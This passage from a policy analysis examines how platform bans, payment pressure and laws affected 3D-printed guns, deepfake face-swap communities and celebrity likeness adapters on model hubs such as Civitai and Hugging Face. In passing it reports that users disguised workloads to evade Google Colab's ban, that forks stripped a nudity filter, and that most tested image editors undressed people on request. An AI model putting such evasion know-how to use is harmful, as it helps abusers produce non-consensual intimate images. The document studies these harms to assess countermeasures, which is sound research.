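Schaufelbühl and colleagues found 70 cases involving printed guns in the United States (about 0.2 per million people), 40 in Canada (about 1 per million) and 15 in Australia (about 0.6 per million). All three countries publish a lot of information about such cases. The higher rates in Canada and Australia seem to support the idea that people print guns mainly where they can't buy them, but most European countries, which also have strict laws, had fewer than 0.1 cases per million.

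These rates are hard to compare because the search covered few languages and the study counted mainly illegal activity. In most American states, people can legally make a gun at home for their own use, so a project that would lead to arrest in Sydney may be legal in Texas. The American figure therefore leaves out most of the printed guns that Americans make.

The extremist cases raise the same difficulty. Britain, which has banned nearly all handguns since the 1990s, had nine of the 35, more than any other country. This may be because would-be attackers turn to printing when they can't buy guns. Britain may also record more cases because it prosecutes earlier. Three of the nine involved only files, and British prosecutors readily use a terrorism law against people who possess such files for a terrorist purpose. In other countries, many of the extremists also had ordinary guns, so lack of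 access can't have been their only reason for printing them.

Gun laws seem to affect which printed guns people make. Most guns built around a single printed component turned up in the United States, where that approach works best, while hybrids were the most common type in Europe and Oceania. Strict laws on gun parts pushed people towards designs that take more work, but did not stop them from making guns. Four of the study's European cases were offers to sell a finished hybrid for between €900 and €2,500, so some people evidently preferred buying a gun to making one. Six of the eight cases in which someone fired a gun were in the United States.

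### How designs survive removal

The designs improved because people worked on them together. Online groups publish drafts, and volunteers build and test them, report what fails and help beginners. According to Everytown, this is how crude single-shot pistols developed into semi-automatic guns. Better instructions also mattered, since each guide made the next person's attempt easier. Most members are hobbyists and gun-rights supporters, and many of the best-known designers have condemned extremists who use their work, though extremists can still use it. But Everytown quotes other designers who were pleased to see their guns among the weapons police had seized. It also cites research showing that the creator of the best-known hybrid rejected racism in public but posted racist and violent messages anonymously.

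Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that when YouTube and Reddit tightened their rules on gun-making content, the groups moved to file-sharing and chat services that let them continue. A 2023 study by some of the same researchers, cited by Everytown, found more than 1,000 designs at 2,100 places online, including ordinary file-storage services. It found that sharing sped up from 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022. The people who spread PGP abroad did much the same with its code, but they mostly had to keep a single program available, while the gun designers had to move a working community, which is harder to rebuild than a collection of files. The platform bans may have cost the groups members or slowed their testing, but nobody seems to have measured this.

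Thingiverse, a large free library of designs for 3D printers, had banned weapons for years. In July 2025, under pressure from Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, it began to screen uploads automatically for gun parts. The screening could plausibly keep gun files away from people who browse the site for toys and household gadgets, though it will do little to stop someone who is prepared to search elsewhere. Keeping the files from casual browsers matters because some makers are very young. Detroit police, for example, found a 14-year-old running a gun-printing business from his home. The three case collections described above all end before July 2025, so they can't show whether the screening has worked.

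### Laws against the files

By mid-2025 three US states had laws against distributing gun files. Delaware and New Jersey made it a crime, while California lets officials and others sue the distributor. New York followed in May 2026. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) reports that the state banned distributing or selling the files, and possessing them with intent to make guns without a manufacturer's licence. The Australian state of New South Wales goes further and punishes possession of the plans.

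Possession laws let police act before a gun exists, but police rarely discover the files unless they are already investigating the person for something else. The laws are therefore more useful against a suspected terrorist than against the thousands of other people who may have downloaded the same design.

The main objection to such laws in the United States is that a design file is speech, because it contains information that people study, criticise and improve. The judges in Bernstein's encryption case gave source code constitutional protection for similar reasons, although their ruling no longer stands as precedent. Opponents argue that if the state can ban a design file because someone might misuse it, it could ban a chemistry textbook on the same grounds. Defenders of the laws reply that a printable file is more like a machine part than a textbook, because its user can send it to a printer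 without reading or understanding it.

The reply is convincing for a ready-to-print file. It is weaker for drawings, test reports and advice, which people do read and which make up much of what the designer groups produce. A law that respects this distinction would leave most of their discussions legal. It would also still allow the method used for PGP, when volunteers rebuilt the program from a printed book. In practice, a file ban mainly affects American hosts with a known address and something to lose.

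### Blocking the printer

New York and California have also tried to control the printers themselves. New York's law bans the sale of printers that cannot block gun parts, except to buyers with firearms-industry licences. Software would compare each print job with a library of known gun parts and block any job that is too similar. In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Bragg said the law "could be a complete game changer". But the requirement begins in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the state's experts decide that the technology isn't ready.

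California's bill started out just as ambitious. Earlier versions, which CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, would have had the state write performance standards, publish a list of approved printers and ban the sale of all others from 2029. They would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking software in order to make guns. The version that became law on 26 September 2026, listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026), drops the deadline and the crime. The state must now wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard, and then has up to two years to issue its own rules, which could arrive as late as 2031. If ASTM has not published a standard by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one.

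Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that ASTM never will, because reliable detection is impossible. Many gun parts have the same shapes as harmless objects, and if the software allowed a hand drill, designers would make guns that resembled drills. Stevenson writes for a 3D-printing trade site and opposes such laws. The head of the Association of 3D Printing supports the bills but also told the Associated Press that they were "not going to work". An employee of a company that sells shape-matching software disagreed, calling the technology mature. The critics and the employee are partly talking about different tasks. Software can probably recognise an unmodified copy of a known design, which might stop a teenager with a downloaded file. It is much less likely to stop a community that already tests and revises its designs and would work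 on getting past the filter too.

Stricter matching would also block more harmless objects, and software that inspects every print raises privacy concerns. Millions of existing printers would not have the software. Other states are considering similar laws, according to *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws* (Stevenson, 2026).

### Parts and ammunition

The evidence is better for controls on physical goods. In 2022 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) ruled that many gun kits counted as firearms, so sellers had to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority to make the rule. Everytown credits the rule and new state laws with reducing the number of kit guns that police recover in crimes.

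California's figures give this some support. According to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), police there recovered 37% fewer untraceable homemade guns from crimes in 2025 than in 2021. The total includes printed guns, so printing can't have fully replaced the missing kits. The control could have an effect without stopping every hobbyist, because the kits came from companies that needed customers and shipping. The most recent drop is weaker evidence. Recoveries fell 17% in 2025, but gun homicides in the state fell 19%, so that drop may reflect less gun crime.

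In August 2026 a federal judge barred the government from enforcing parts of the rule against Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation. Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports that he found violations of the Fifth Amendment and of a historical tradition of making guns at home. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) notes that the order also covers future members, so anyone who joins the foundation appears to gain its protection.

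A printed gun needs ammunition, and a home printer can't make a working cartridge. Most European countries and Australia generally require a licence to buy ammunition, while most American states do not. This should make a printed gun much less useful in England than in Alabama. It may partly explain why so few cases outside the United States involved anyone firing a gun, but Schaufelbühl and colleagues did not report how often police found ammunition with the guns, so nobody can test the idea with their data. Some dangerous uses of AI have a similar bottleneck, since a person with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, but making fake intimate images does not, because the image itself does the harm.

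## Face-swap software: from a Reddit forum to a marketplace

In November 2017 an anonymous Reddit user opened a forum, r/deepfakes, for videos that put the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers. The code for making the videos soon circulated there. By January 2018 someone had built an easy-to-use program around it, and in February Reddit banned the forum. The people making the videos moved to their own site, MrDeepFakes, which stayed online for seven years. Reddit's ban probably reduced activity for about three years. Later measures made face-swapping slower or more expensive for some people, but better software and other websites offset much of the effect.

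A crude fake video can still hurt the person in it, whereas the Liberator pistol was so crude that it hardly threatened anyone. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li et al., 2024) notes that viewers often know a video is fake and don't care, while the woman depicted may suffer trauma, a damaged reputation and lost income however realistic it is. A Vice reporter asked a lesser-known YouTube celebrity how she had found out about the fake videos of her. Close to tears, she explained that her middle-school-age viewers had come across them and wanted to know if it was really her.

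### From code to a program in two months

Face-swapping software trains a neural network on many pictures of two people, such as a performer and a celebrity. The network learns to reduce a face to a compact description of its expression, angle and lighting, and to rebuild each person's face from such a description. When the network rebuilds the celebrity's face from a description of the performer's, the celebrity appears with the performer's expression. At first, users had to install programming tools and run the code by hand.

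FakeApp, a free desktop program released in January 2018, gave the same method a graphical interface. It had a reported 120,000 downloads by March. Some of those people will have given up or downloaded it twice, but the number is still far larger than the roughly 1,500 accounts in the surviving record of the forum. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that posting on r/deepfakes peaked in the month FakeApp came out. Press coverage also contributed, as newspapers and magazines had begun writing about the forum in December. One member later wrote that 100,000 people had tuned in because of the media. FakeApp did not make the work easy, since about half of the forum's threads were about technical problems.

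FakeApp let more people make face-swaps without improving the method. This easy version took two months to arrive, compared with about seven years for a reliable printed gun and 25 for effortless encryption. It came quickly because the code already worked and somebody just had to build a usable program around it, whereas gun designers had to invent a better gun. This is only one case, but it suggests that a forecaster should expect an easy version within months once working code is public and people want it.

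Other programmers copied the original code to GitHub, a site where people share software and work on it together, and used it to build free programs. One selling point was that anyone could inspect the code. A developer on one of these projects recalled that the maker of a program whose code was not public had hidden software in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

### After the Reddit ban

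Reddit removed r/deepfakes in early February 2018, and Twitter and Discord took down similar groups. MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban. Timmerman and colleagues collected the new site's public forum posts up to August 2021, compared them with an archive of the Reddit forum, and closely read 148 discussion threads. From the start of 2020 the new forum averaged about 725 posts a month, or 9.5% of the Reddit forum's peak.

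Part of this fall would have happened without the ban, because January 2018 was the height of the novelty. The comparison also leaves out private chats and a busy Russian-language group on Telegram. Still, one member complained in August 2018 that the community had lost many people to the bans, and feared it would not survive another. Han and colleagues also describe the site's first few years as quiet. The ban probably drove away people who had come across the forum while browsing Reddit and would not look for a pornographic website to replace it.

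The people who stayed were more commercial. The Reddit forum had averaged about seven requests a month for paid videos, while MrDeepFakes had 70 in August 2021. Of all request threads on MrDeepFakes, paid or free, 98.5% were for sexual material. Because of the bans, many members also came to see the site as the only safe place to learn. When someone set up a chat group for one of the main programs, others replied that it would soon disappear.

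Beginners often arrived at MrDeepFakes by accident. Timmerman and colleagues sampled thirty face-swap tutorials on YouTube and found that more than half linked to two programs whose GitHub pages sent users to the site for help. Someone who wanted to learn film effects could end up among people paying for fake pornography. The researchers argue that removing technical help along with the videos pushed both onto MrDeepFakes, and they recommend well-run forums for legitimate users. But Reddit's existing forum for non-sexual face swaps did not replace MrDeepFakes as a source of help, and a mainstream forum would also have taught some of the people who made the abusive videos.

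### How far developers' norms reached

The Reddit ban did not affect the code on GitHub. A 2019 case study of GitHub's role concluded that the face-swap project was deliberately spread to places with little moderation, where people could keep making the videos. The study traced where the code went, but did not measure how many people used it or establish what the programmers thought they were doing.

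For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues put that question to eleven men involved in one of the open projects, including its leaders, moderators and users. The project had a public statement against making videos without consent, and its forums banned anyone who discussed sexual material. The researchers chose it because its members were unusually willing to talk about ethics, so it shows roughly the most that developers' norms could do.

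The leaders thought refusing to help was their best means of control, because the software was hard to use and a beginner who could not get advice might give up. They were also protecting the project's reputation. Google had dropped the project from search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader removed pornographic images from old discussions and adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one before removing the login page. The norms were sincere, but pressure from companies the project depended on helped maintain them.

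The project's licence let anyone use and alter the code for any purpose, and the leaders believed they could not take that permission back. They had considered a filter to block nudity but decided against it, because anyone could delete it and publish a "fork", a separate copy of the code, and users would then move to a version with no rules. One participant disagreed and thought a filter would stop a lot of people, because most who want fake pornography aren't interested in how the software works.

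Both sides were partly right. Han and colleagues found nine forks of a simpler face-swap program that did have a filter, and seven of the forks bypassed it. One of those seven also had a more convenient interface. A filter may therefore stop people until somebody shares a copy without it, and after that only people who don't find the copy. Refusing to help had the same weakness, because members of MrDeepFakes answered the questions that the project would not. They preferred a rival program, partly because its developer didn't object to pornography.

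Even this project did not enforce its rules everywhere. One of its leaders sometimes learned from crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He ignored this because the reports helped him fix bugs. He thought he could discourage such people but not stop them.

### What a fake video cost

Han and colleagues copied the public parts of MrDeepFakes in October and November 2023, without downloading any videos. The site had grown rapidly since 2021 and held 42,986 videos of about 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion total views. Of the people who appeared most often, 95.3% were women, mainly actors and musicians.

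The forum also worked as a market where buyers described the video they wanted and sellers replied, usually in private. The researchers studied a random sample of 263 of the 830 paid requests, then searched all 830 for prices. Only 58 posts named a price that someone was willing to pay or accept. These prices averaged $87.50 and ranged from $1 for a one-minute clip to $1,500 for a scene so complicated that a moderator thought it needed a professional effects artist. Moderators warned buyers that anything under about $50 would be poor. Because most deals took place in private messages, the average is only a rough guide.

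To learn what made the videos hard to produce, the researchers read 25 guides and the discussions around them. They identified three difficult inputs, and the community had a way of supplying each:

- Face images. Guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the person, from many angles and in different light. Members collected and cleaned these sets and usually shared them for free.
- Skill. About half the threads in the sections on making videos were about fixing problems. Four in five questions got an answer, typically within three and a half hours.
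- Hardware. Training needed a good graphics card, which some members could not afford, so many of them used computers over the internet.

These bottlenecks kept the number of makers small. The site had about 611,000 public profiles, but only 1,880 accounts had uploaded a video, and 657 of those supplied more than 95% of the videos. But one capable person could serve thousands of viewers, and a buyer could get a video for $87.50 without any skill. The difficulty of using PGP held back almost all of its users, but difficulty gives much less protection when skilled people can sell what they make.

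Private people had some protection that film stars lacked, because a face swap needed thousands of pictures. The site's rules also allowed videos only of celebrities with a minimum number of followers, but moderators enforced them poorly. Of the 1,942 people the researchers looked up, 271 fell far below the minimum, including 29 for whom they could find no online presence. Two users had put 38 Guatemalan newsreaders into more than 300 videos. One buyer asked for a video of someone he described as his partner, and later thanked the seller for making it within a week from a few photos.

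Newer programs weakened this protection. Han and colleagues found 17 software projects designed to work with very little data, and the makers of some said a single picture of a face was enough. The results were worse in difficult scenes, so experts could still charge for careful work, but someone who wants to humiliate a classmate may not need that quality.

### GitHub and Google's free computers

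In May 2022 Google banned people from training face-swap models on Colab, a service that provides graphics processors, some for free. This was a serious loss for makers without a good graphics card. Members of MrDeepFakes linked to Colab more than to any other online computing service, and one had written that it did in an hour what took his own machine a day.

By the next month, members were reporting that their sessions kept cutting out. Others soon found ways to disguise what they were running, and some asked to discuss these methods privately so that Google wouldn't find out. In July 2024, some people could still use Colab for face-swapping, while others got errors. Members also recommended buying a graphics card, which cost money, or renting from other companies, which came with fewer instructions.

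Han and colleagues conclude from these discussions that the ban raised the cost of making videos and may have turned away people with less money or skill. That seems likely, but nobody has counted the people who gave up. Public requests for videos more than tripled between 2021 and late 2023, so the ban did not stop the site from growing, though it may have slowed the growth. Google owned the machines and could interrupt a session in progress, but that control lasts only as long as makers need to borrow them.

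GitHub acted later, in August 2024, when it disabled the page for MrDeepfakes members' favorite program for breaking its terms of service. The program had been public for years, and Han and colleagues had already found 13 forks of it among the links that members shared. Eight months later, *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) still described it as the most popular tool for making such material, but based this on how many GitHub users had bookmarked it, not how many were running it. The same paper found about 7,200 GitHub projects under the search term "deepfake", but that total is a poor measure of abuse because it includes tools for detecting deepfakes.

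GitHub might have done more by removing the program's link to MrDeepFakes earlier, while the site was still small. The program's GitHub page had sent beginners there for years. The leaders of the stricter project complained about this to Widder and colleagues. They had to clean up their own pages, while a rival that linked to a pornographic site apparently faced no such demands.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

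On 5 May 2025, visitors to MrDeepFakes found a notice saying that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, that data had been lost, and that the site would not return. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* (2025) reported that nobody outside knew which provider had withdrawn or why.

The closure has two common explanations. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) noted that a week before, the House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or fake, without their consent. The investigative group Bellingcat (2025) noted that the site closed soon after journalists had approached a man they identified as a key figure behind it, and thought the two events seemed related. Either event, or both together, could have alarmed a provider. Exposure alone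 had not closed the site before. *Der Spiegel* had said in January that it had identified the person behind the site, which then ran for another four months. The cause remains unconfirmed, so the closure is weak evidence that either legislation or journalism can shut down such a site. If the notice was truthful, the site failed because it depended on a supplier it could not replace.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined what happened on three other sites over the next 23 weeks. For each section devoted to fake sexual images, they built a combination of other pornographic sections on the same site whose past activity had closely matched it. They used the combination's later activity to estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure.

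On one site, the deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more new or returning contributors. Another site received about 103 more posts a week labelled as AI-generated than expected, while posts labelled as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly. A 4chan board where people ask for sexual images received about 3,300 more posts a week than expected. With only nine other boards for comparison, it had a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck.

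The study shows that the vote and the closure did not lead to a general collapse, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the growth. Activity on the first site had begun to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan had just been offline for eleven days. Image generators were also improving during these months, which would increase the number of AI-made pictures but not the number of ordinary ones used for comparison. Nor do the figures show whether the total fell, because a post on these sites may be a single picture, while MrDeepFakes specialised in videos.

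Post counts also don't measure a benefit to the women in those videos. MrDeepFakes had about 43,000 videos in one place, labelled with names and easy to search, and that collection went offline. Copies may survive elsewhere, but a colleague or relative is less likely to come across them.

The 4chan data suggest that the people at risk have changed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86% asked for a fake sexual image of someone. Most requests seemed to target private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Other users made the images and posted them in reply. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes Telegram groups that fill similar requests with Grok, a commercial chatbot. Someone who can use such a service, or an adapter that lets an image model reproduce one woman's face, no longer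 needs most of what the MrDeepFakes forum taught.

Celebrity deepfake sites also continued to operate. In June 2026 the US government seized the web addresses of two of them, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized twelve more. These sites sold videos of about 1,200 people, and investigators will keep watching for them to reopen at new addresses, according to his office's announcement, *Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Ali, 2026).

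## Fine-tuned image models on sharing sites

Making a face-swap video usually took thousands of pictures and a new round of training for each target. From late 2022, hobbyists could instead fine-tune an open-weight image model on a few dozen photographs of a woman, save the result as an adapter and post it on a model hub. A stranger who downloaded the adapter could then type a description of a scene and get a picture of her in it.

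By the end of 2024 Civitai, the largest hub for image models, held more than 34,000 files of this kind. In May 2025 it banned them, mainly because payment companies insisted. Volunteers saved thousands of the files, but the copies were much harder to find, so the ban probably reduced the files' use. The number of fake pictures may not have fallen much, though, because newer software can make a fake nude from a single photograph without an adapter.

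### A face as a small file

Stability AI published the weights of its image model, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a closed model released four months earlier. OpenAI blocked sexual requests and celebrities' names, and the researchers know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate images of particular people. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. The model was also trained on web images that included a lot of pornography. Developers can reduce the amount by filtering the training data.

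Stable Diffusion could not draw someone who wasn't in its training data. DreamBooth, a technique released that September, solved this by training the model to link a new word to one person, using three to five pictures. LoRA adapters then made the result easy to share. Users could combine an adapter for a woman's face with a model that somebody else had fine-tuned for pornography. The two makers did not need to know each other, and the adapter's page could show only ordinary portraits. Most of the celebrity adapters discussed in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 investigation, were explicitly meant for two pornographic models.

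*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study, found that many makers trained their adapters on as few as 20 pictures, although some of the most popular adapters used about 200. One video tutorial advertised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but this was not a test result. Such cards are expensive, but people who only use an adapter can manage with a less powerful one.

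Each new face-swap video also took additional skilled work, whereas the maker of an adapter does the work once, and strangers can then produce any number of pictures without help.

### How many likeness adapters there were

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and at least 80% were LoRA adapters. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open-weight image model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 33,804 adapters in January 2025 using a different label, Civitai's flag for real people. The two counts must cover mostly the same files, but their agreement makes a large error unlikely.

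Hawkins and colleagues manually reviewed about 15,000 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux models and found 2,083 that reproduced real people, 96% of them women. The most popular files mostly depicted actors and musicians, but one adapter depicted an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 different people, but they relied on language models to recognise names, so they would have missed a classmate or a neighbour.

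It is harder to tell how often people used the adapters for sexual images, because the download total doesn't show what they did with the files. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, but until May 2025 it allowed adapters for real people if the sample pictures weren't sexual. Of the "Celebrity" models, 0.2% were tagged "nude" and 14.5% "sexy", but the ban gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

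Money probably motivated few makers, since all the "Celebrity" models together had earned roughly $1,500 in tips. Civitai users could also offer a reward for a custom model or picture. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and found 323 for real people. The true number may be higher, because they could search only the text of requests with explicit pictures. Even so, hobbyists gave away about seven times as many adapters in December 2024 alone. Cutting off payments to makers would have removed little of the supply, but Civitai itself needed card payments to run its business.

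### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues. On 23 April 2025 it banned pictures of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that payment companies had pressured Civitai into the changes. Civitai kept likeness adapters on the site but stopped people earning money from them and made them harder to find.

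This did not satisfy Civitai's card payment processor. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card from 23 May. On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. Its post, *Policy Update* (2025), called the removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new American and European rules.

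Most of the evidence about what the payment companies wanted comes from Civitai, which had an interest in blaming someone else for an unpopular decision. But the order of events supports its account. Civitai had tolerated the adapters for two and a half years, tried a milder rule in April, and banned them in the week it lost its card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a second hub, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July and also cited payment companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others the same year, asking them to find and drop sellers of deepfake tools and images.

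Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and volunteers used that time to copy other people's files too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat group with hundreds of members who moved the files to Hugging Face, partly with a program that uploaded them in batches. They gave the copies meaningless names so that searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. A separate archive site matched the old names to the new copies.

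Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media's reporter a list of the deleted models with the digital fingerprint of each file, and the reporter used it to find more than 5,000 copies. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face by July 2025. The share that survived is at least that large, because the volunteers were still uploading and nobody can count private copies.

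Hugging Face could have used the same fingerprints to find exact copies automatically, but it waited for complaints. When Transformer sent it a list of links, it removed some of the models but did not ban the few accounts that had uploaded most of the archive.

### A count across eight hubs

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs, including Civitai, Hugging Face and an archive site, up to May 2026 for image models advertised for harmful uses. They started by listing everything that at least one hub bans or restricts in its published rules, which all but the archive have. The list had ten categories, from sexual content and deepfakes to false health information.

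Searches for 99 keywords based on these rules produced 42,906 candidates. GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, examined each candidate's title, tags, description and sample pictures. It first kept the 28,948 candidates that made images from text, then the 23,947 of those that advertised a restricted use. Two people checked a sample of 500 at each step and found that GPT-5 was right at least 90% of the time.

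The definition of harm is very broad, since a model was included if any one of the seven hubs restricted it, even if the hub that hosted it had no such rule. The largest of the overlapping groups, 17,499 models for sexualised poses and camera angles, would break the rules of only three hubs. A further group of 9,065 infringed intellectual property, typically by reproducing fictional characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models, or 4%, advertised the likeness of a real person, so the total is a poor measure of tools for abusing real people.

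The researchers also tested 170 of the models on harmful prompts and had another AI model rate the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On their advertised uses, the fine-tuned models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for their base models, so the base models already had much of the ability to make such pictures. The test did not measure how well an adapter reproduces a particular face. Base models usually can't reproduce the face of an unknown person.

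Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the 23,947 models were mirrored from other hubs. Most of these, 8,318 of 9,760, were on the archive site, where every entry comes from somewhere else. On the other seven hubs, only about 9% of models carried a label showing that the hub had copied them.

They also found that 997 models Civitai had banned were still available on the archive site, making up 11.99% of the models there and about 4% of the full 23,947. The 11.99% is the share of the archive that consists of banned models. Judging a ban requires knowing how many of the banned models survived, and the 5,000 copies of 50,000 deleted files are better evidence of that.

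The study recorded a jump in models arriving at the archive from Civitai on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first round of new rules. More of the study's models dated from that month than from any other. The archive held 62% of that month's models, and 79% of those had arrived from Civitai on that day. The jump seems more likely to have been a bulk copy by the archive or its volunteers than a migration, as Wang and colleagues call it, since thousands of hobbyists rarely move on the same day. They suggest that the new rules influenced where developers published, but new models of the kind they studied kept appearing on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May. The jump also came four weeks before Civitai banned likeness adapters, so it isn't evidence of how their makers reacted to that ban.

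The archive mainly stores descriptions and links, and many of the files are on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one, which makes it hard for moderators or other users to notice what they contain. Hugging Face could remove a large part of the archive by acting against a few hundred accounts.

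### Did fewer people use likeness adapters?

There seem to be no published download figures for likeness adapters after the ban. The 34,439 "Celebrity" models of 2024 are not directly comparable with the 935 that Wang and colleagues found in 2026, because the two studies searched in different ways. Hawkins and colleagues could use a tag that covered every celebrity, while Wang and colleagues used general keywords, which would miss a file that carried only a woman's name or no meaningful name.

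Average downloads are no better as evidence that users followed the files to the archive site. Models there averaged about 23,000 downloads, compared with about 1,500 on Civitai, but the archive copies its information from other hubs and may have copied their download counts too. A dozen models with over a million downloads each also raise the averages.

The indirect evidence suggests a fall. Before May 2025, someone browsing Civitai for fantasy art could come across an adapter for a famous actress and download it in a few seconds. Afterwards, they had to know that an archive existed and look for it. Most of the deleted files had not reappeared on Hugging Face two months later. Makers also lost their audience and a public ranking of the most successful creators of celebrity models. They had earned almost nothing, so the audience was probably much of their reward. Reddit's ban on its deepfake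 forum seems to have driven away casual users in a similar way. None of this would have stopped a determined person or anyone who had already saved the files.

The size of the fall is unknown, and it is hard to tell how much payment pressure contributed to it because other changes happened around the same time. MrDeepFakes had closed on 5 May, and the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May. Image software was also changing. An image editor alters an existing photograph according to a typed instruction, so it needs one picture of the target and no adapter.

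*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined image editors on Hugging Face, where people can run many models in a web browser through demonstration pages called Spaces. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the researchers asked nine of the most popular editors to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so. They then set up a decoy that collected requests without producing pictures, and it received 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and most of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. About 6.7% targeted a minor.

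The decoy's visitors were looking for an image editor, so they don't represent everyone on Hugging Face. But nothing on the page invited sexual requests, and the result suggests strong demand more than a year after Civitai's ban. A letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites the audit's separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, which found that only 3% showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced and none checked what users asked for.

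Likeness adapters mainly served people who wanted pictures of celebrities, because someone had to think a person was famous enough to make an adapter for. An image editor can work from any photograph of a person. This may help explain the shift towards private individuals on 4chan, which *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) also reports. Fewer people may therefore be using likeness adapters while more people become victims.

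Video seems to be developing the same way. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of it for models that make videos. One open-weight family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the results for sexual models and 41% of the other results. Search results are only a rough guide to what people use, but they suggest that a few companies' decisions about publishing weights still determine which tools most hobbyists have.

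### Laws on images, platforms and tools

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required sites that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can take action against sites that fail to comply.

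The removal duty can help a woman whose picture is spreading on a social network. It helps much less against an adapter, which can produce a different picture every few seconds, because she has to find each one before she can report it. The duty does not cover the adapter itself, which is not an intimate image. As of July 2025, neither the US nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools, according to Transformer.

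The best evidence that the act has had an effect is that Civitai mentioned new regulation when it banned likeness adapters, a year before the 48-hour rule applied. But the threat to its card payments was more immediate, and the law alone might not have been enough to prompt the ban. The post counts that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected from other deepfake forums end in autumn 2025, before the 48-hour rule applied, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

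The European Union's ban covers the tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. Under the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), no one may market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

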